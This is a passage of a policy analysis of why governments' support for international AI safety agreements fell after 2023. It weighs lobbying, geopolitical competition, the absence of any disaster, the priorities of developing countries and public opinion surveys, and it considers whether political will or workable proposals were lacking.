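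Competition does not easily explain why support was higher in 2023, because the United States was already restricting chip exports to China when both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. The stakes must have risen afterwards, most likely because of the money involved. OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue by mid-2025, and drones using AI had also proved militarily useful in Ukraine. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, a 2025 analysis of how AI executives talk, attributes the shift to a combination of technological, commercial and political forces. That explanation is plausible but hard to test, because all three were growing at the same time.

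China looks like another exception, since it kept endorsing international texts while racing to catch up, but those texts cost it nothing.

Months before the American election, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) named competition between states, weak international institutions and disagreement over priorities as obstacles to cooperation on AI. Their account is more convincing than most later ones because they wrote it without knowing how the Paris summit would turn out.

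### Company lobbying

The best evidence for lobbying also comes from France. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, had been Macron's digital minister and a founding member of his party. In 2023 he warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if it cost too much to comply with, and France's position moved in the direction he wanted. But Macron had promoted start-ups since 2017, so he may not have needed much persuading.

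Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, reaching $175 million in 2025. This figure covers every digital issue and doesn't show what the money achieved on AI. They also say that France and Germany weakened the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. The requirements survived in some form, so the companies won only part of what they wanted.

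Companies can also influence policy through research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper, points out that AI companies produce or fund much of the evidence regulators use, and compares some calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. The comparison is fair in some cases, but asking for more evidence is not always a tactic. Sunak cited the need for more evidence when he chose not to legislate in 2023, and then funded an institute to collect it.

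Companies may be much better at weakening a particular rule than at persuading governments to create one. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for global intervention, and the United States refused. But when technology leaders opposed a long government review of new models, the final order shortened it.

### No disaster after the warnings

In 2023, prominent people in AI, including the head of OpenAI, warned that AI could cause human extinction. Nothing like that had happened by the Paris summit, and the public had found chatbots useful. If this was why support fell, the decline should have been gradual in most countries, and support should have recovered after any serious incident.

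This explanation doesn't account very well for the decline, because France changed its position within a year of the first warnings and American policy changed suddenly. It accounts better for the recovery. The incidents of July 2026 gave Washington and Beijing a reason to talk, and by September concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

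Four months before those incidents, Wilkinson and colleagues argued that only a crisis might produce rapid progress on international rules. They cited the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to conventions on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the Basel III banking rules. They accepted that not every crisis has this effect, and called the response to COVID-19 disjointed. In their view, crises help most when institutions and technical expertise already exist. So far the July incidents have led to a communication channel and more talks, but no binding rules. The incidents may have been too small, or governments may not have had a plan ready.

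### Countries that wanted access and development

France also invited far more countries than Britain did, most of them without a frontier AI developer. The emphasis of the summit texts could therefore have shifted even if no government had changed its mind.

African governments had different priorities. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, a 2026 study of their AI strategies and public statements, found that nearly all of them stressed development. When they discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and they paid little attention to frontier AI. Kenya and Nigeria engaged with these more immediate risks more than most. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, but they did not make such harm a priority at home.

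This probably explains much of the New Delhi declaration and some of the Paris one. But it can't explain why the G7's statements moved in the same direction as the summit texts, since the G7 had the same seven members in 2023 and 2025, all of them rich. The governments that had worried most about frontier risks changed their own emphasis.

### What safety advocates asked for

In 2023, "safety" covered so many topics that opponents could attack whichever ones they disliked. Kraus notes that some Republicans saw the word as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused one nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched "Biden-era censorship". The G7 code of conduct had made this criticism easier because it covered misinformation and climate change as well as biological threats.

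Vagueness doesn't fully explain the loss of support, because specific requests had mixed results. The Trump administration kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, but dropped the work on discrimination. Biden's reporting threshold was very specific, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. A precise proposal is easier to carry out, but companies can also see exactly what they would lose. France opposed the EU's rules for general-purpose models because they would have placed real obligations on Mistral.

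There was also a reasonable argument for waiting. Kraus gives the example of a law requiring one round of tests after training, which would work badly if future models kept learning while people used them.

### What the public wanted

Public opinion didn't turn against safety as the official texts did. Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 32 countries and found that attitudes to AI had barely changed since a jump between its 2022 and 2023 surveys.

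The most useful survey for comparing countries is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They first asked how strongly people agreed "that AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement was well above the midpoint in every country, and highest in China, Britain and the United States.

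Each person then compared nine pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". It came from governments or technology firms and applied nationally or internationally. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points overall, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was clear in every country except China, where it was too weak to rule out chance. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain also preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

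The American government disagreed with its public on safety, but not obviously on international cooperation. The two countries most needed for any international agreement were the two whose publics were not asking for one. Respondents with high incomes, university education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. If politicians resemble this group, that may partly explain why their support for safety fell when the public's did not.

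The survey's questions covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so its results provide little evidence of views on loss of control or biological weapons. A single survey also can't measure change over time.

Other polls suggest public support is broad but not very firm. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* combined ten questions from ten countries and found 61.6% support for international AI governance. Support for a treaty was 59.5%, but that figure comes from four questions in one country. Brookings reviewed about 1,800 survey questions and found that many people in Britain and the United States held mixed or inconsistent views.

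Trust in government doesn't explain the national differences either. According to the Pew Research Center, 89% of Indians trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. Yet Indians were the ones who preferred international rules.

Politicians may also have judged that few people would base their vote on the issue. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, published in June 2026, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Although GZERO Media (2026) reported that this put it ahead of immigration and energy security, nearly two-thirds of respondents did not rank it among their top concerns.

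### Missing will or missing proposals

Wilkinson and colleagues blame a lack of political will. They argue that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies at home, and that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training. If they are right, better summits and clearer principles won't help. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI after the Paris summit, concluded that he and others had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing.

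Some of this unwillingness arguably depends on how a proposal is designed. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China objects to one kind of inspection. It would object less to a scheme that counted chips or left inspections to each country's own regulator. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks before a crisis, which would make little sense if proposals didn't matter.

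The British government, in explaining why it did not sign in Paris, and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face are among those who blame a lack of proposals. Their best argument is that even a willing minister had no text to sign. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written before the Paris summit, was more positive about what the meetings had achieved, but it also called for a better structure and strategy.

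Governments ignored the proposals they did have, which weakens this side's argument. France is the strongest counterexample. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Bouverot's commission recommended a World AI Organization, which would have set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The statement from her own summit didn't mention it.

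Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, saw Britain's presidency of the G20 as a chance to secure global guardrails against loss of control, if the United States and China would join. But Breese found that in late 2026 the British government was still struggling to agree on how far its own AI rules should go and which risks they should cover.
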